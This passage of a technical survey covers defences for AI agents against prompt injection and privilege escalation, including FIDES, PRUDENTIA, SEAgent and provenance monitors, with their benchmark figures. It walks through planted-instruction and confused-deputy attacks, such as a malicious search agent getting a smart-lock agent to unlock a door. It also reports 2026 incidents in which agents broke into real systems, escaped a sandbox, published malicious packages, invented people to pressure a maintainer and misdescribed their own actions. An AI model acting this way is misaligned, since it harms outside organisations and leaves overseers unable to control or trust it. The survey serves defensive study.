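On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic GPT-4o agent. With FIDES but no policy checks, 21 succeeded, because the agent could still open a variable and follow what it read. With the checks on, none succeeded. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes, but the researchers found that these were calls FIDES had blocked, actions the policy allowed, or changes to text that did not affect the agent's actions.

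The basic agent also stopped every attack once it had label checks, so the benefit of hiding text lies mostly in the number of tasks the agent can still do. These are the shares that GPT-4o completed without an attack:

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

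FIDES recovered much of what the basic agent lost, except in travel, where the policies already allowed most actions and GPT-4o had trouble using variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised the travel figure to 68%, so newer models may well do better still. Many of the remaining failures were intended: several banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES is designed to prevent.

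The formal guarantee in FIDES, explicit secrecy, covers only direct flows of data. Suppose an agent comments on a public issue only if a private file mentions a merger. The comment may contain nothing secret, but anyone who knows the rule can infer that the file mentions a merger. Preventing this would effectively mean forbidding the agent to write anything public after reading anything private, which was judged too restrictive for FIDES.

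### Asking the user to trust a source

PRUDENTIA, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, shows the agent the policies that apply to its tools and the label on its context. The agent can then take the policies into account when planning, instead of discovering them when the software blocks a call. The agent also has to justify opening a variable and list the calls it expects to make afterwards.

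The agent can also ask the user to endorse a source. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each of which needs a consequential action. If the agent opens the email without an endorsement, the context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the software relabels it as trusted and the agent can do all ten without asking again. Michael and Roesner therefore classify PRUDENTIA as a system that asks the user to override its default policy, and they note that it can ask on every query.

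With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of the AgentDojo tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 35.5% for the basic agent with labels. It needed about a third as many approvals as the agent that asked about everything. With o4-mini, it needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

On WASP, a benchmark with simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit, PRUDENTIA blocked every attack and never asked for approval. But the user's tasks were only to post a comment or vote for a post, so the agent had no reason to open anything a stranger had written.

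Endorsement seems riskier than these results suggest, because Kolluri and colleagues assume that the person makes the right decision each time. If an email has nine genuine items and one planted one, a user who approves each call individually can notice the odd one when it arrives. A user who endorses the whole email has to notice the planted item beforehand, because after endorsement the call it leads to looks as trusted as the others. PRUDENTIA has no equivalent of endorsement for private data, because Kolluri and colleagues decided that whether sharing is safe depends too much on the situation. The user approves those calls one at a time.

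They leave the design of the prompts for later, but suggest showing the user the labels and where the data came from. *AOHP* (2026) describes an operating-system design that comes closer to this. It replaces private data with references before the data reaches the agent, and can explain a request by giving its source, purpose, destination and effect.

Other recent systems differ in when they interrupt the user. *SPIDES* (2026) applies label tracking to browser agents, and asks the user about a consequential action if untrusted information is in the context or anywhere in the call, including inside a variable. This is stricter than letting a message contain text from the web, and will presumably lead to more prompts. When a call is blocked, *APPA* (2026) searches a registered set of policy changes for a safe way to continue, which could spare the user some prompts.

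### Estimating influence instead of tracking it

Another way to reduce false alarms is to work out which inputs affected a request. In 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues proposed a method that looks for a small part of the context that produces a response much like the original. The system then generates the response again from that part alone and gives it that part's label. If the agent had read 20 issues but its answer depended only on issue 12, the answer would take its label from issue 12. This is safer than guessing which inputs had influence, because the model generates the final response without the other issues in its context, though they could still have affected which part the system kept.

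RTBAS, a 2025 system, has two estimators. One uses the model's attention, the internal weights that help determine how much each part of the input contributes to the output. The other asks a language model to judge.

PROVISO learns from examples which actions to allow. It sits between the agent and its tools, and compares the proposed action with an alternative, such as refusing. The software marks each piece of text as trusted if it came from the user or the system's owner, and external if the agent found it while working. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay an invoice to account B, but the invoice contains an instruction to pay account C instead. The invoice may supply the amount, but only the user can authorise the recipient, so PROVISO ought to reject a payment to C.

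PROVISO learns to estimate the probability *p* that an action is unsafe, without being given this rule. It blocks the action if *p* exceeds a threshold *τ*. The operator picks *τ* using development data, which are examples set aside for tuning. A lower *τ* blocks more attacks but also more legitimate work. Yan and colleagues have to train PROVISO separately for each setting.

They report that PROVISO beat the best competing defence by 13.84 points on a test of malicious agent skills and by 7.07 points on a test of unsafe tool calls. The measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases caught):

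F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These results concern whether a skill or a call is unsafe, not where it came from. PROVISO also scores each action without identifying its source, so an approver would learn that a request looks suspicious but not which comment to check. It still depends on the software correctly marking the text as trusted or external.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tests how accurately an agent's actions can be traced to their sources. Its auditor, NeuroTaint, reconstructs the path from source to action, even when a text changed the agent's decision without appearing in the result or took effect much later. On 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935. Its F1 score was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES, but its developers designed the benchmark around the flows it was meant to find. NeuroTaint also runs offline, after the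 agent has acted, so as tested it could help explain an incident but not inform a decision to approve an action.

#### What the errors mean for a flag

If these rates held in practice, about one real influence in 15 would have no flag. The approver would see what looks like an ordinary request, and people who are used to flags may check unflagged requests less carefully. An attacker can also try different wordings until the estimator misses one. Conservative label tracking doesn't have this weakness as long as the record is complete, because its errors are unnecessary flags.

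About one alarm in 13 would be false, pointing to a source that had no influence. That share would probably be higher for an agent that rarely acts on outside text, since it would trigger fewer true alarms.

Even a perfect estimator of influence would flag many harmless requests, because users often want the agent to act on what it reads. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, similarly distinguishes evidence that supports a decision from events that merely caused it. A false note in an agent's memory, for example, can cause an action without giving any good reason for it. An approver needs to know both what caused an action and what supports it, but a measure of influence covers only the cause.

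It would be sensible to use conservative labels to decide which irreversible actions to block, and estimates to make the flag more specific. A card could state as fact that the agent had read issue 15, then add that the issue probably determined the choice of repository. The approver would still know what the agent had read, even if the estimate was wrong.

### How well does a working monitor do?

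The monitor behind the Cumulative Consent Ledger tracks files with ordinary software and makes no extra calls to a language model. When an agent proposes an action, the monitor computes what the action would do, given everything that has happened, and compares this with the user's restrictions. It returns "allowed" or "violation", or "unknown" if its record has a gap.

Hossain and colleagues tested it on 120 requests that broke the user's rules and 120 matching ones that didn't:

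| | Reported as a violation | Reported as unknown | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that broke the rules | 107 | 6 | 7 |
| Legitimate requests | 5 | 2 | 113 |

The monitor detected 89.2% of the violations, and 95.5% of its alerts were correct. It detected 38 of the 40 violations that were visible in the request itself, but only 69 of the 80 (86.2%) that depended on earlier steps, as in the invoice file example.

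They also ran two agents with and without the monitor acting as a gate, blocking both violations and unknowns. The gate reduced the share of malicious runs that ended in an unauthorised effect from 43.3% to 5.0% with Llama-3.1-8B, and from 48.3% to 5.8% with Qwen3-8B. With the gate, each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs.

Removing parts of the monitor shows what the record contributes:

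| | Multi-step violations detected | Legitimate requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full monitor | 86.2% | 4.2% |
| Without links between files and their sources | 60.0% | 5.0% |
| Without any memory of earlier steps | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Without the user's restrictions | 37.5% | 12.5% |

Provenance helps, but it isn't enough by itself. Without the user's restrictions, the monitor missed most multi-step violations and raised three times as many false alarms. A flag that names the vendor's note will probably be more useful if it appears beside the user's request for totals only.

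Both agents used small models that anyone can download. The 120 violations were scripted as five versions of each of 24 attack templates, so they vary much less than 120 separate attacks would. Half the test requests were violations. If only 0.5% were, and the other rates stayed the same, about 10% of alerts would be correct instead of 95.5%. That would still be far better than flagging everything the agent does after reading an untrusted page. Recall on multi-step violations fell to 75.0% against attacks designed to avoid detection. The researchers had fixed those attacks in advance, so a real attacker who learned from each failure might do better.

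### What breaks the record

A monitor can track only the events visible to it. When Hossain and colleagues hid some of the events, recall on multi-step violations fell to 63.8%. Blocking every case marked "unknown" stopped most of the harmful actions, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 76.7%. An agent that can run shell commands can easily create such gaps. For example, it can copy a private file to a new name with a program the monitor doesn't watch, and the copy then appears to have no history.

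Work passed between agents can lose its labels in the same way. Suppose a coding assistant sends a sub-agent to read the open issues, and the sub-agent replies that the fix requires access to `acme/billing`. If the software records only that the reply came from the company's own sub-agent, the record omits the stranger who wrote issue 15. The reply has to carry the labels of everything the sub-agent read, even though this will often make it untrusted.

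An agent's memory can carry untrusted content from one session to another. An agent might read a malicious web page on Monday and save a note that the auditor has a new email address. On Thursday, in a new session with no other untrusted content, it reads the note and sends the accounts to that address. A system that labels only the current session's content will not detect that the address came from an untrusted source. Christodorescu and colleagues include an attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory, called SpAIware, among their 11 case studies of real attacks. The remedy is to store each note with its labels, and *APPA* cites one system, MemLineage, that tracks origins across long-term memory. Over months of use, though, inherited labels could mark most of an agent's memory as untrusted.

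The survey by Wang and colleagues suggests that such gaps are common. No benchmark in their catalogue tests a complete chain of provenance, and few systems are reported to protect their records against tampering. Without that protection, an agent that can edit the log can remove the evidence of where its request came from. The survey may have missed some works, because Wang and colleagues found them by following citations from 15 starting points.

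A complete record can still be wrong if the labels were wrong at the start. For its AgentDojo tests, the FIDES paper labelled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. This was a reasonable way to test the mechanism, but the labels already covered every place an attack could appear in the benchmark, and an owner labelling a real mailbox has no such list. The paper also used an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, although somebody may have shared it more widely.

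Michael and Roesner add that in systems with such labels, users can often label their own request but not outside data or tools. Even the user's request may need more than one label. FIDES, CaMeL and PRUDENTIA treat what the user types as trusted, so a stranger's text becomes trusted if the user pastes it into the chat. Tallam and Miller propose a separate label for files the user uploads, so that the files' contents couldn't be used in irreversible actions unless somebody made an exception.

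Owners may also want to relabel a document as trusted once software has checked it for planted instructions, as *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* suggests. This would mean fewer flags, but any attack the check missed would reach the approver labelled as trusted.

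## What privilege escalation remains?

An agent with few permissions and a working approval gate can still gain or misuse authority, because both controls depend on assumptions that can fail. Least privilege relies on the agent to use a permission only for the task that needs it, and approval relies on the approver to recognise a bad request. Both also depend on the agent having no other route to the same effect, which Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa consider the most demanding assumption behind their design.

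Privilege escalation usually means that a user or program obtains permissions nobody gave it, such as root's. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it more broadly for agents. Let *T* be the smallest set of actions that would fulfil the user's request, including the values in each tool call and any messages to other agents. An agent escalates if it takes any action outside *T*, even with permissions it already holds. The definition is strict, since an agent that opens one issue too many has escalated. It's also hard to apply, because nobody knows *T* in advance and a system can only approximate it with rules.

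| What happens | Assumption that fails | What still limits the damage | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misuses a permission the task needs | The agent uses the permission only for the task | The permission's scope, and whether anyone can undo the action | Rules about values; drafts that a person completes |
| Permitted steps add up to a forbidden result | Checking each step is enough | A ceiling on combinations within one session | Labels that follow data between sessions and agents |
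| A tool or another agent acts with authority the requester lacks | The agent's own permissions show what it can cause | The permissions of that tool or agent | A check on everyone in the chain of requests |
| A temporary grant becomes permanent | Authority ends with the lease | The envelope | Regular review; no new credentials during a lease |
| An approver accepts a bad request | The approver can recognise it | The ceiling, and approval of one exact call | A second person for actions nobody can undo |
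| The enforcing software has a fault | The software applies its rules correctly | Any control that works independently | Monitoring that can stop the agent; formal verification |

### Harm from a correctly granted permission

Suppose the developer asks the coding assistant to close duplicate issues in `acme/website`. The assistant gets a token that can write only to issues in that repository and expires after 15 minutes. Issue 31 reports that the login page exposes customers' passwords. A stranger has commented that it duplicates issue 12, which the team fixed last week. The assistant treats the comment as true and closes issue 31, and the passwords stay exposed.

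Every permission was correct. The assistant needs permission to close issues in order to close duplicates, and GitHub can't distinguish a duplicate from a genuine report because that depends on what the two issues mean. The ceiling doesn't apply either, since the run combines untrusted input with the power to change something but involves no private data. A provenance flag wouldn't help much, because nearly every closure would be flagged. The assistant could also have misread issue 31 even if no stranger had influenced it.

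The damage is limited to one repository, and the developer can reopen the issue, but only after noticing that it was closed. It would be safer to let the assistant label suspected duplicates and have a person close them, or to forbid it from closing security reports, though either would be somewhat less convenient for the developer.

Ji and colleagues demonstrate a similar problem with CaMeL, which plans its tool calls before any model reads untrusted text. In a smart-home test, the owner asked an agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. The message also contained a planted instruction with somebody else's ID. CaMeL made the calls it had planned, in the right order, and gave the wrong person access. A rule against taking the ID from an untrusted message would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked what the owner asked for. Showing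 the owner the ID before granting access helps only if they know their daughter's ID.

### Permitted steps, forbidden result

In the invoice example, the agent could read the raw rows, create a file and email the auditor, but the user had ruled out doing all three with the same data. The same problem arose earlier on phones, where Ji and colleagues describe pairs of colluding Android apps. One can read the user's Gmail credentials and passes them to the other, which has internet access.

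A ceiling on combinations can stop such a sequence within one session if the session's labels record what the agent has handled. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa acknowledge that their labels can't follow data to an unrelated user or agent. Suppose the coding assistant reads `acme/billing` and writes a design note in the company's shared documents. A week later, another agent quotes from the note while preparing a public announcement, and neither session's labels show a violation.

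As with an agent's own memory, storing the labels with the note can solve this, but only if the document system keeps the labels and the second agent's software checks them. Starting a fresh session does not help if the new session reads the same private material again.

### Authority borrowed from a tool or another agent

An agent with few permissions can still do a great deal if it can ask a more powerful agent to act for it. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem, with the more powerful agent in place of the compiler.

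Ji and colleagues show how this can happen in AIOS-AutoGen, a system in which several agents share a platform and broadcast messages to each other. The user installs a third-party web search agent with hidden instructions to ask the smart-lock agent to unlock the front door before each search. The search agent has no access to the lock, but the smart-lock agent does, and it carries out the request. A search agent without hidden instructions could relay the same request after reading an instruction planted on a web page. The attack also worked on the standard version of AutoGen and on a system in which agents message each other directly.

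When an agent creates a sub-agent, the usual rule is that the sub-agent can receive only permissions its creator already has. Scott, Immuta's security chief, goes further in his interview with Help Net Security, recommending that a sub-agent get only what its part of the work needs, for as long as that work lasts. Neither rule would have protected the front door, because the search agent didn't create the smart-lock agent or give it any permissions. The software that guards the lock would have to look back along the chain:

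authority for an action = permissions of the agent that acts ∩ permissions of everyone whose request led to it

The search agent isn't permitted to unlock the door, so the intersection doesn't include that permission. This extends Silverlock's intersection of task, user and agent to a whole chain of requests.

Applying the rule everywhere would prevent a good deal of useful work. Companies often set up a specialist agent so that others can ask it to do things they can't do themselves. A payroll agent might give any employee their own payslip, although no employee can read the payroll database. The agent's owner has to specify which requests it may fulfil, and for whom. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa leave open how to stop a chain of agents from holding more authority than any one of them could hold alone.

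Tools can also hold extra authority. A tool server may keep a token after the task ends, or have its own credentials that the agent never requested. The issuer's records won't include this authority.

### SEAgent: rules for the whole chain

Ji and colleagues designed SEAgent partly to catch these chains. It uses mandatory access control, in which a system enforces central rules that the programs under its control can't change. They distinguish five forms of escalation by where the bad instruction or action comes from:

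- a malicious user's own request
- text planted in a tool's results
- text planted in a database that the agent searches for background information
- a message from another agent, which turns the recipient into a confused deputy
- an untrusted third-party agent that misuses its own tools

SEAgent works as follows:

1. Before any agent runs, somebody labels every tool, agent and database. A tool's labels cover what it acts on (local, external or physical), whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its output is trustworthy or personal.
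2. While the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph of who passed information to whom. It adds an arrow for each message, tool call and result.
3. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the graph with its rules, starting with the most specific.
4. The first rule that matches allows the call, denies it or asks the user. If no rule matches, the call goes ahead.

Written loosely, the rule for the front door is:

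```
deny:  unverified agent -> any steps -> tool above low sensitivity
```

The graph contains a path from the search agent through the smart-lock agent to the tool that unlocks the door. SEAgent therefore blocks the call, even though the smart-lock agent is trustworthy and has permission to make it.

A planted instruction can also take effect during a later request. SEAgent therefore clears the agents' context and the graph after each request. A separate model picks out the earlier messages and results that the next request needs, and SEAgent restores them with their place in the graph, so the history of any restored instruction is still recorded.

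#### Test results

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an agent with no defence and 0.8% of the time against IsolateGPT, an earlier system that runs each tool in isolation. None succeeded against SEAgent. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted instructions that Ji and colleagues extended to cover poisoned databases, attacks on the undefended agent succeeded between 7% and 80% of the time, depending on the type of attack, and SEAgent again stopped them all.

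They measured the cost to legitimate work on a different benchmark, API-Bank:

| | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tool calls, tasks with one tool | 70.3% | 54.0% | 74.7% |
| Correct tool calls, two tools | 79.3% | 37.3% | 71.3% |
| Correct tool calls, three or more tools | 63.4% | 37.3% | 67.9% |
| Legitimate tasks flagged, one tool | – | 5.3% | 0% |
| Legitimate tasks flagged, two tools | – | 18.3% | 0% |
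| Legitimate tasks flagged, three or more tools | – | 5.9% | 5.1% |

These runs had SEAgent's memory switched off. In a separate test with memory on, SEAgent averaged 68.3% and the undefended agent 73.0%, a difference Ji and colleagues call modest. The gap was larger on two-tool tasks, where SEAgent scored 50.0% and the undefended agent 74.4%.

There is much less evidence for teams of agents, where SEAgent's design is most distinctive. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for confused deputies or untrusted agents, so they rely on the smart-lock case. They also ran SEAgent on a benchmark with several agents, but without labels or rules. That test measured speed and task success, but it couldn't show how often the rules would block legitimate teamwork.

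The perfect scores also depend on correct labels. SEAgent's only two false alarms on API-Bank came after the agent consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled unverified. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in real use. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this change would remove the false alarms by reopening the gap the rule is meant to close.

Labels apply to a whole tool and don't change while the agent runs. The tool that reads GitHub issues would have the same label whether the developer or a stranger wrote the issue. If the owner rated closing an issue as moderately sensitive, SEAgent would stop the agent from closing issue 31, but it would also stop it from closing any real duplicate.

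SEAgent also allows anything its rules don't mention, which is the reverse of fail-safe defaults. Several incidents in 2026 contradict Ji and colleagues' assumption that agents escalate only when hostile text or a hostile person prompts them.

### Temporary grants that become permanent

When SEAgent prompts the user about a call, the user can choose "Always allow this pattern", which creates a permanent rule that takes priority over existing rules. The rule covers only one exact path, but it still lets a user in the middle of a task make a lasting exception to a policy that is meant to be mandatory.

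Permission creep is the gradual build-up of access that nobody removes. It happens when human employees change jobs and keep their old permissions. Scott argues in Help Net Security that agents have a different problem, because one agent may work for several people with different permissions and may create further agents. If an agent gains one permanent permission for each of the ten employees it serves, it ends up with ten, although no employee's work needed more than one.

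Each addition may look reasonable by itself, so Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa recommend checking the whole proposed baseline against the ceiling. The envelope still sets an outer limit, as long as the owner doesn't keep widening it to match the baseline.

Even when a lease expires on time, access created during it can remain. An agent with ten minutes of administrative access to a repository could invite a collaborator, or set up a webhook that sends data to an outside server, and both would remain after the lease ended. The simplest protection is to treat creating new access as a separate, more serious operation, and either forbid it during a task or require approval each time. The issuer should also record what the agent created, so that someone can remove it.

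### Wrong approvals and faulty software

Approvers will accept some bad requests, as the tests of people and automated reviewers showed. Binding each approval to one exact call limits the damage from a mistake to that call. A second approver who hasn't been working with the agent is a sensible addition for irreversible actions. Programmers often do this already, with one person proposing a change and another deciding whether to accept it.

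Faults in the enforcing software are harder to prepare for, because every decision may look correct in the log. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose keeping the credential issuer small and checking it with a model checker, a program that explores every sequence of requests up to a certain length and reports any that breaks a limit. They haven't built the issuer yet. Such a check also wouldn't detect mistakes in the labels or the list of credentials, because it relies on both being correct.

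A second control should therefore work independently of the first. OpenAI counts unauthorised actions by a model among the risks of its GPT-6 Astra system, even when no user is malicious. It wants safeguards that can quickly detect and contain such actions if the model's training fails to prevent them.

### Agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

In several incidents in 2026, agents went beyond what their operators intended, with no outside attacker involved. The restriction that should have stopped them was missing in some cases and failed in others.

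#### Missing restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic found these runs by reviewing 141,006 runs in total. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of information.

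The prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. The prompt also did not limit where the models could look. The models therefore had authority that neither company knew about, and only the prompt's false statement discouraged them from using it.

| Model | What resulted | What the model did when it saw signs that the target was real |
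|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company | Persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation |
| An internal research model (one run) | It broke into one company's application | Stopped |

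The earliest incidents date from April, and Anthropic discovered them in late July. By the time of its report, it had reached two organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were doing the exercise they had been set and mostly believed the targets were part of it. That seems fair for much of the activity, but less so for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 recognised that a system was real and continued.

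The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models in July 2026. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters. It didn't tell the agents to leave real people and organisations alone, because it didn't think the instruction was necessary.

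In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it notes that several attempts narrowly failed because a person was alert.

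One agent also left public messages explaining how other agents could reuse the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Those agents gained authority that no list of their permissions would have included. This reuse also means the ten runs weren't independent, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often this would happen elsewhere.

A mistake in some runs led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. This probably encouraged the behaviour but doesn't fully explain it, since agents also overstepped when they had the instructions they needed. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox. They overstepped using the internet access AISI had granted.

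#### Restrictions that failed

OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment in July. According to Anthropic's summary of OpenAI's disclosure, they exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Better instructions to the people running the test wouldn't have prevented this, because the barrier was in place and they had reason to think it worked.

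Another barrier failed on 20 September, when an agent that OpenAI was training to work offline reached a public chatbot, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI didn't stop the training run until about two and a half hours later. Monitoring limits the damage only once a person or other software acts on the alert.

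OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because of the model's own behaviour. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user, and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes used its access to external tools and services when doing so could be unsafe. The press accounts describe no harm outside the tests.

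The model had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between pushing through obstacles and staying within scope. Sometimes the obstacle is a missing permission, and an agent trained to persist may try to get past it as it would any other obstacle.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had recently resumed training its most capable models after cutting off their internet access. The article gives no figure for how well the new model stays within scope.

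### Does a more capable agent weaken these controls?

Agents don't consistently get better or worse at respecting limits as they become more capable. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that gives a model difficult or impossible tasks and checks whether it goes beyond the permitted targets. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none.

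AISI found the opposite order in its simulations, where GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some tests, Astra continued after being told explicitly that anything not listed was out of scope. It sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope, then took it anyway because it seemed harmless or because nobody had expressly forbidden it. These tests also ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and AISI cautions that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation.

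A good result on one test of obedience is therefore weak evidence that a model will obey in another situation. Anthropic suggested that a clearer prompt would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Stating the scope clearly is worthwhile, but it is less reassuring as a general remedy because a model can read the scope and still go beyond it.

The usual reply is that a limit outside the model works without the model's cooperation. A token that can only read issues can't be used to change code, however capable the agent is. AISI similarly concluded from its incident that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

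The reply is sound if the limit works correctly and covers every route to the effect. Otherwise, the agent's capability matters. A more capable agent is more likely to find a connection that its owner overlooked or a fault in the software that enforces the limit. It may also be better at persuading an approver, and it can do more with the permissions it legitimately has. None of this weakens the read-only token itself, but the owner can rely less on gaps elsewhere going unnoticed.

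Even specialists find it difficult to cover every route. Anthropic and Irregular missed an open internet connection for months. AISI knew about its connection, but granting "internet access" also allowed contacting strangers and publishing code. AISI is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a run. Cutting the connection completely, as OpenAI did for training, is easier to check than filtering it, but an assistant that works on GitHub needs the connection. Its developer would instead have to restrict the assistant's token and network destinations, and search the machine for any other credential the assistant could use.
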